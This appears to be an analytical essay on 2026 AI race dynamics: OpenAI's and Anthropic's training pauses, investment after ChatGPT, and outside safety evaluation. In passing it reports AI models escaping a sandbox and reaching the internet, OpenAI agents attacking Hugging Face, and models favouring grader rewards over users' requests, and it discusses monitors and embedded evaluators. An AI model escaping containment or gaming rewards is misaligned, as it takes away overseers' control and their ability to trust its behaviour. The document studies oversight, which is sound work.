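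## What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their frontier work in 2026. These pauses could serve as natural experiments in how rivals respond when one developer slows, a response the race models have to assume. Rivals kept releasing models during the pauses, and no public evidence shows that any of them sped up because a competitor had stopped. OpenAI also matched one of Anthropic's safety promises. But the pauses were so short and partial that even a strong reaction would have been hard to see.

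### OpenAI's halts in August and September

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Smaller runs continued, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI призупинила розробку нових нейромереж через ризик втрати контролю*.

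The new precautions may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. 24tv.ua cites a preliminary estimate that monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models. As an illustration, if monitoring also took a fifth of the computing power available for research, research would go about 11 percent slower, using Gan's exponent of one half. OpenAI would then lose another two weeks roughly every four months.

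In the wider September pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on September 20, after a model in training found a way onto the internet. It resumed both on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that it now trains these models on a stored copy of the web.

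OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). For three weeks, rivals that relied on its public statements would have thought it was still paused.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In November it confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back. But it stayed in the market, agreeing in early December to supply other models, including Sol 6.2, to the coding tool Grok Build, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

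### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to a model release. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Holding back a release keeps a model from customers and imitators, but the developer can still use it for its own research. In August, Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

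Anthropic's delay of its next model drew the most attention. The company has moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says it needs the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

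Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Safety research is exempt.

Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on October 26 in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages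 anyway.

Even a genuine six-week delay at Anthropic might set the frontier back by less than six weeks. If Anthropic still had the three-week lead over OpenAI that it held on September 1, and OpenAI did not slow down, OpenAI would take the lead halfway through the delay and the frontier would be set back by about three weeks.

### Planned releases and possible responses

A frontier model takes months to build, so a company that releases one shortly after a rival pauses had almost certainly planned the release before the pause. The table separates such releases from actions that could be responses to a pause. The dates of Anthropic's releases come from Tech Trenches. The dates of Google's releases come from a weaker source, a repost on Freedom Bunker titled *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

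| What a rival did | When | Could it be a response? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, two days into OpenAI's pause and before OpenAI disclosed it | No |
| Google released four Gemini 4 models | Mid-October to November 18 | Only the release dates could be |
| Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, after OpenAI had resumed | Unlikely |
| OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators | September, soon after Anthropic did | Yes |
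| Anthropic delayed pretraining | Disclosed October 26, after OpenAI's September pause | Possibly, though Amodei gives other reasons |
| OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay | The timing could be |

Google might have released a Gemini model a few weeks earlier than planned because OpenAI had paused. Checking this would require comparing the release dates with Google's earlier schedule, which isn't public. PYMNTS's headline, which contrasts OpenAI braking with Meta accelerating, has the same problem. Meta's speed is a race effect only if Meta would have gone slower had OpenAI kept training.

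### Amodei's essay and the promises that followed

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-level access. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

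This is the clearest case of matching in 2026, but it concerns oversight, not speed. Mowshowitz also finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

The day before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had raised the idea at a staff meeting of a voluntary joint pause with rival companies. But OpenAI's September pause was its own decision. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it didn't quantify, and that it didn't know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

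Anthropic's pretraining delay might count as matching a rival's restraint. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If Anthropic felt able to wait because its closest rival had fallen behind, then OpenAI's pauses slowed Anthropic too, which is how restraint spreads in the race models. Amodei's account, that Anthropic simply decided to hold itself to a higher standard, fits the dates equally well.

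Amodei claims that Anthropic also influences rivals in a different way, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He believes this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

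On this view, if Anthropic loses its lead by pausing, it also loses some influence over safety. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's racing makes rivals race too, and that Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still set an example. The pauses don't settle the disagreement, because none of them clearly moved a company from first place to second for long enough to see whether rivals stopped copying it.

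### Too small to detect

Epoch AI's index of capabilities rises by about 15 points a year, so a company that stopped completely for two weeks would fall about 0.6 points behind its own trend. That is close to the size of an ordinary revision to the index. For example, the scores for OpenAI's o1 in two editions of Epoch's data differ by 0.4 points.

The race effect would be even smaller, because it depends on how much rivals change their speed. In Gan's illustrative model, rivals slow by about 16 percent when one of three companies permanently cuts its research to almost nothing. The table applies that figure to halts of different lengths, assuming 15 points a year and a complete stop.

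| Length of halt | Points lost by the company that stops | Points lost by a rival that slows by 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Two weeks | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Five months | 6.3 | 1.0 |

A rival would have to sustain this reaction for about five months to change its score by one point. A 16 percent speedup would be just as hard to see. The real pauses were partial, so their effects were probably smaller than those in the table.

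The index also rises only when a company releases a better model. The median lead on it has lasted about seven weeks, so many two-week pauses would begin and end without a new record. If a rival sped up or slowed down its research in August, the effect might not appear in public scores for months.

### Shared causes and overlapping dates

Two companies that slow down after the same events may be responding to those events rather than to each other. The Hugging Face break-in in July alarmed the whole industry. By late November, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Either company might have wanted to show restraint before Congress acted, whatever the other did.

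The talk of slowing began before the incidents. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in June for an international body that could slow frontier development. A few days earlier, Anthropic had asked for the option to pause. So the September statements partly repeat positions both companies already held.

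The companies also chose when to pause, possibly at moments when they had little to lose. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power by September 11 that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Nine days later it paused training. The model's escape onto the internet explains the date, but a company short of chips gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

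The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped in August, so neither company shows how the other would have behaved in a normal month. Google, Meta and xAI are better comparisons, but they faced the same news and political pressure.

The year's events rule out the strongest version of the argument that competition forces every developer to keep going. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for 11 days without an agreement from anyone, and was still a leading developer afterwards. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its announcement either. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at the close. None of this tests Karnofsky's prediction that some close rivals would exploit a pause by Anthropic, because he meant a pause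 that might last for years.

### A better experiment

A better test would start before the pause. Each company could give an outside evaluator its planned training dates, release dates and allocation of computing power, and define what would count as speeding up or slowing down. The evaluator could then compare the plan with what happened. This method, called preregistration, would answer Tech Trenches' complaint about the November date and show whether Google had moved a release.

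A reaction to a pause would show up much sooner in logs of computing power than in test scores. Suppose the share of computing power a company uses for capability research normally varies by 2 percentage points from week to week (an invented figure). A fall from 50 to 35 percent, as in Gan's model, would then be obvious in the first week. Embedded evaluators could collect these logs without publishing them. METR has done something similar at Anthropic, where it used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. Detecting a response to a short pause would also require weekly records from every rival.

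OpenAI has begun publishing another possible measure, its models' perplexity over time, which shows how well they predict text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Comparisons between companies matter less here, because each company could be compared with its own earlier trend. The missing reasoning gains are a bigger problem, because many of them come from reinforcement learning, which is what OpenAI paused. Outsiders also can't check the numbers, which come from OpenAI's internal code.

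Longer pauses would provide better evidence, especially if companies paused at different times, in an order drawn by lot. A political shock would then affect both the company that was pausing and those that weren't, so comparing them would better isolate the effect of the pause.

Amodei's proposed law could create some of these conditions. He wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Companies finish models at different times, so their waiting periods would often be staggered, and evaluators could check whether rivals changed speed during each one. But rivals would know that they would have to wait too, and might react differently than they would if one company stopped alone.

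## Money and people drawn in by one developer's demonstrations

A developer can speed up the whole field by showing that AI is worth paying for. Investors then back other AI companies, and students train to work at them. This part of the acceleration effect can outlast the developer. Investment in AI has risen enormously since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but nobody has isolated OpenAI's part in the rise. When two people argued about it soon after the release, one guessed that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the other guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

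### From a demonstration to an earlier arrival

Before a demonstration, investors don't know whether a method will work or whether anyone will pay for the result. A successful product shows everyone that it works and that people will pay. Venture capital funds then back start-ups, the boards of large companies approve bigger budgets, and graduates who might have gone into finance choose machine learning. The money buys chips and data centres and the new staff run more experiments, so a given capability arrives sooner.

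Most of the money and people that a developer's demonstrations draw into AI would stay if the developer later shut down. The money ChatGPT attracted is therefore a reason against founding OpenAI, but only a very weak reason to shut it down now.

Only part of the extra money that AI companies raise after a demonstration adds to research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they raise an extra $20 billion. If half of it would have gone into AI later that year anyway, and the companies spend 40 percent of the rest on research, the demonstration adds $4 billion to research.

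### Investment before and after ChatGPT

The longest series comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers money raised privately by AI companies around the world.

| Year | Private investment in AI | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | |
| 2022 | $113.0 billion | −22% |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | −8% |
| 2024 | $151.5 billion | +45% |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | +128% |

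ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, and investment fell the following year. Higher interest rates probably hid ChatGPT's effect, so the fall is weak evidence that it put investors off. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) warns that interest rates, investor sentiment and single large deals can all move these figures, which also leave out what listed companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own AI.

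According to Stanford HAI, private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, more than tripled in 2025 to $170.9 billion. The rest of the total, which went to other AI companies and serves as a rough comparison group, therefore rose by at most 84 percent. This suggests that investors were responding to something about generative AI in particular, and not only to cheaper money. But the comparison understates the effect if chatbots also made investors keener on robots, and overstates it if generative AI companies took money that the others would have received.

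Capital spending by large companies, on things like buildings and chips, rose earlier. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew 70 percent per year after March 2023, reaching nearly $500 billion in 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reports that capital spending by operators of very large data centres rose almost 180 percent over three years, or about 41 percent per year. The figures differ partly because they cover different companies and start at different dates.

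Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Epoch AI's trend pointed to $770 billion for those four plus Oracle. Spending has stayed close to a path that began in 2023, so there is no obvious jump to attribute to any later model.

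Investment also depends less on demonstrations once customers are paying. By mid-2025, generative AI was adding about $50 billion a quarter to the revenue of large data centre operators, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX*. Investors can change their minds about AI spending. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value on October 29, 2026, after publishing their results, as investors worried about the cost of AI.

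### Share and bond prices around model releases

Event studies look at prices for a few days around an event, when fewer other things have time to change. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures each company's exposure to AI by how closely its shares moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. Around releases by frontier developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent over five days. After adjusting for standard influences on share prices, the gap was 0.9 percent and only weakly significant.

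The market reacted less to other developers' releases, which this study uses as a comparison group, so the gap probably reflects what frontier models can do and not just the publicity that comes with any launch. Borri and colleagues also cite Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that companies with highly exposed workforces outperformed the least exposed by about 5 percent after ChatGPT's launch. But the most exposed shares outperformed by 0.34 percent a week even in weeks without a frontier release, so much of the revaluation happened without a new model to prompt it.

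These studies support the first step, in which a release changes what investors expect companies to earn. They don't show that investors then put more money into frontier research.

Bond prices are harder to interpret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examines bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after 47 model releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models, rose by about as much around open-weight ones, and barely moved overall. Theory suggests that yields would rise around both kinds if every release made investors expect faster growth. Björkegren notes that attributing these movements to the releases requires release dates to be unrelated to other influences on yields, which would not be true if a developer waited for a calm market before launching.

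A demonstration can also make investors expect less spending. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and reported unusually low costs, and Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent as investors concluded that developers might need fewer chips. But Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that demand for AI chips didn't fall over the next 18 months. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at close to ordinary frontier prices, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6 percent, while shares of Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival of Moonshot also known as Z.ai, fell 35.1 percent.

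Taboga doesn't attribute any of these falls to the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran.

### Researchers and new companies

Hiring seems to have responded later than capital spending. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines an index of AI hiring in 27 countries. The median was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.80 in 2024 and 7.96 in 2025. Part of the rise was a recovery, since the median was 3.43 in 2020. Countries that attracted more venture capital tended to have more AI hiring a year later, but the link is barely statistically significant and disappears in some versions of the analysis.

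Most evidence about researchers moving between companies comes from individual deals. Former OpenAI staff founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines, which raised $13 billion and $2 billion respectively in single rounds in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Together, these rounds made up about 4 percent of the year's private investment. Not all of this money should be attributed to OpenAI, because without OpenAI the founders would have worked elsewhere and investors might have backed them there.

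Money can also raise researchers' pay without adding researchers, because new ones take years to train. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. A deal like this moves experienced people from one company to another.

### One developer among several causes

Better chips, falling costs and rivals' own projects helped make ChatGPT possible, and they would have attracted money without it. Epoch AI finds that the new computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The 2023 surge followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, but it was led by Nvidia's H100, a chip designed before ChatGPT came out. Comparing growth before and after ChatGPT would therefore count Nvidia's contribution as part of OpenAI's effect.

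A comparison group can remove some of these shared causes. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares how business formation changed after the end of 2022 in small areas where somebody had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 and in those where nobody had. This removes the effect of anything that influences both kinds of area equally, such as interest rates. But better chips would also help the areas with AI expertise more, so the design can't separate their effect from ChatGPT's. It also misses any money that ChatGPT drew into both kinds of area equally.

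The best evidence for separating one developer's effect on investment from that of the technology as a whole would be an equally impressive rival product released at nearly the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demonstration leads investors to put in an extra $30 billion a year, and that a rival would have given the same demonstration four months later. The first developer is then responsible for four months of extra investment, or $10 billion in total. If there were no rival, it would be responsible for the full $30 billion every year.

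The rival must have started independently, because a gap shortened by imitation would understate the first developer's effect, as it does with copied discoveries.

### Converting money into months

Computing power for training grows quickly anyway, so extra computing power is equivalent to a head start. The head start in months is

12 × ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

where x is the extra computing power as a fraction and g is the factor by which it grows each year. If training compute grows about fivefold a year, 10 percent more is worth 12 × 0.095 ÷ 1.609, or about 0.7 months. Doubling it is worth only 5.2 months. At slower growth the same increase is worth more, because the field would take longer to get there without it. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, 10 percent is worth 1.2 months.

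In the earlier invented example, losing 0.7 months adds about 1.1 percentage points to the 33.0 percent probability of catastrophe. The conversion assumes that capabilities depend on computing power alone and that the increase lasts. If investors lose interest after a year, most of the head start disappears.

It also assumes that 10 percent more money buys 10 percent more computing power, which isn't true when chips are scarce. If the price of chips rises by 1 percent and manufacturers respond by making E_s percent more, total spending rises by about (1 + E_s) percent. So only a fraction E_s ÷ (1 + E_s) of any increase in spending buys extra chips, and the rest goes to higher prices. The elasticities in this table are invented.

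| Elasticity of chip supply, E_s | Extra computing power from 10% more money | Head start at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on supply | 10% | 0.71 months |
| 2 | 6.6% | 0.47 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.24 months |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

Supply has been tight in practice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts of a chip together, as the bottlenecks in 2025. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Power also limits supply, because a data centre can't run its chips without a grid connection, however many chips its owner can afford.

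Even when total supply is fixed, frontier developers can get more computing power by outbidding other users. Most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have increased theirs faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share. Once frontier developers have most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers do, and extra money will buy them less. Over several years, though, high prices encourage manufacturers to expand. Some of the money that followed ChatGPT may have bought few extra chips in 2023 but led to more of them in 2026.

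### Christiano's estimate and his critic's

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to make ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano asks whether this safety research did harm by making AI more profitable. His "wild guess" is that his own work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

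He thinks others would soon have developed RLHF, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He also expects that holding back investment early would make it grow faster later from a lower base, cancelling much of the delay. He gives more weight to the criticism that people worried about safety helped train large language models at all.

A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact and noted that no other capabilities-focused company had built its own RLHF system by then, except Anthropic, which had many of the same staff.

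Christiano answered that ChatGPT was a shock because people had underestimated existing models, and that they would have found this out by the time of GPT-4 anyway. He would rather ask how much investment was brought forward and by how long, and he calls replaceability "a huge correction term". His argument defends RLHF better than it defends OpenAI, because OpenAI also made GPT-4, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT and led Epoch AI's index for almost a year. A rival could have impressed investors with a weaker model than GPT-4, but without OpenAI, investors might have waited much longer than four months for one.

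The two then found that they agreed about the money. The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year. The formula above gives 0.6 to 1.6 weeks for a lasting increase. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

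The critic estimated that ChatGPT hastened AGI by eight to sixteen weeks. He guessed that the money it attracted was three to five times as effective at hastening AGI as other AI spending, because more of it went directly towards AGI. That would make it equivalent to a 6 to 25 percent increase in AI spending. But if computing power grows fivefold a year, a head start of eight to sixteen weeks requires 28 to 64 percent more of it. The rest of his estimate must come from a small chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race. He was even more worried that it had brought in more companies, since he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AI developers.

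He later found support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which came out a few months after ChatGPT. He judged it too badly behaved to be commercially viable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would mean the simpler methods were a poor substitute, but he was relying on another commenter's guess.

The same $10 billion would matter less today. Adding it to $200 billion is a 5 percent increase, equal to about 11 days of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Adding it to the roughly $730 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026 is a 1.4 percent increase, equal to about three days. There are also fewer investors left who could be persuaded by a new model that AI can make money.

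## Does safety research need a frontier developer?

Frontier developers spend part of the money they attract on safety research. Anthropic has long argued that the most important safety research requires frontier models, and that a company that cares about safety therefore has to build them. Recent work supports only part of this argument. Researchers often need the newest models, but outside teams have learned a lot from models they didn't build.

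### Anthropic's argument

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says the need for safety research on frontier models is a major reason it exists. It thinks the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow, because they are most worried about models that don't exist yet. Anthropic also thinks that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence of it.

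Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in a shorter version that the Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted in December 2025. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Anthropic adds in its current policy that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument depends on AI coming regardless. If a danger appears only in the strongest models and nobody builds them, nobody needs to solve it yet. So Anthropic needs the replaceability claim before it can use safety research as a reason to build. It also needs three further claims:

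- The research needs frontier models, because older or smaller ones won't do.
- The researchers' own company must build those models, because access to another company's isn't enough.
- The research lowers risk by more than building the models raises it.

### Which research needs the newest models

Some safety research doesn't need a frontier model, even by Anthropic's account. In 2023, the company planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to be dangerous, and it ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. By then it had also had some success with small language models in interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers.

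Other research needed a large private model in 2023 but no longer does, because open-weight developers have since matched models such as GPT-4. Once a downloadable model is good enough for a method such as Constitutional AI, researchers can develop it without owning a frontier model.

Studying how a method changes with scale requires models of many sizes, and the newest model extends the range only slightly. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the newest model uses about 1.7 times as much as one four months older. A series of models covering a thousandfold range of compute would lose about 8 percent of that range, on a logarithmic scale, if it stopped four months short of the frontier. The missing part could still matter a great deal, because models sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably as they get larger.

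Frontier models can also do some of the research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. Unless agents running on a model four months older would have done worse, this result isn't a reason to build frontier models. Because the agents succeeded every time, we can't tell how much weaker they could have been and still succeeded. Ten is also a small sample. Even if the failures were chosen at random, the success rate on similar ones could be as low as 74 percent, because at that rate ten successes in a row would still happen one time in twenty.

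An outside team could rent similar agents once a developer sells access to the underlying model. But to test its fixes, the team would need a model whose training it could change, and that might have to be an open-weight one.

AI agents were less reliable at helping outsiders investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The three investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reconstructing an incident may be harder for agents than fixing a known failure, because no simple test can show whether the reconstruction is right.

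Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations, internal states that a model can put into words, required access to the model's internals, which a customer who receives only text doesn't have. An outside team could try similar methods on an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can inspect, but it couldn't tell whether the results would hold for a closed model several months ahead.

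Researchers can use open-weight reasoning models to build a chain-of-thought monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They still have to test the monitor on each new frontier model, because a model trained differently may reveal less in its written reasoning.

### What outside teams have managed

Anthropic wrote in a 2023 footnote that access through an API, the connection customers use to send requests to a model, wasn't enough for effective safety research. It thought it had to develop models internally to work on interpretability, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Since then, developers have given some outsiders much more access than customers get.

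For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw chain of thought and a version of the model that OpenAI called "railfree". METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Rivals have also tested each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes an exchange in August 2025. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. By the time they published, both companies had released newer models, which they said had improved.

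The evaluation group Apollo Research has studied OpenAI's models during training. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group's joint work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader rewards over what users ask for.

The table lists these and three other projects by outside teams. The last column is a judgement based on the question each project asked.

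| Project | Models | Special access | Could an older or open-weight model have served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw reasoning and a "railfree" version | No, the question was about this model |
| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | Seven, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber filters switched off | Perhaps not, since five of the seven did nothing out of bounds |
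| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI's internal agents | Six days on site | No, it concerned one incident |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange, August 2025 | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 models | Some safeguards relaxed | For developing the tests, but not for judging these models |
| Apollo Research's work on reinforcement learning | OpenAI models | Models at different stages of training | Partly, if researchers trained an open-weight model in a similar way |
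| METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report | Claude models | Internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | No, the question was about Anthropic's own risks |

In four of the six cases, studying an older or open-weight model probably couldn't have answered the question. That supports Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models. But none of the researchers in the table had to build the model they studied, which counts against the claim that access isn't enough. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's frontier models, but they didn't need their own to do it.

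The table includes only work that outsiders did, so it can't show that outsiders could do all safety research. Most of these projects measured or investigated a model's behavior. Trying a new way of training a frontier model requires permission to change the training and a lot of computing power, and a developer is much less likely to give outsiders either.

Outside access also creates security risks. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A similar theft from a team with access to unreleased models could be much worse.

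### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The September 2026 pledges to admit embedded evaluators could remove much of the difference between access and ownership. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said such evaluators could observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. These ties seem to conflict with the standard that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, which Anthropic set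 a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The companies also disagreed with evaluators about publication. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

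On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content.

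METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the need is strong enough. The restriction matters little for investigating an incident, but it could hinder interpretability research, which depends on knowing a model's architecture.

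Anthropic has therefore largely kept its pledge for one team. Its other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16 and describes the agreements as pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz considers all four groups good choices but finds that their access is nothing like an employee's. For example, they can't read internal Slack messages.

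| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
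| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

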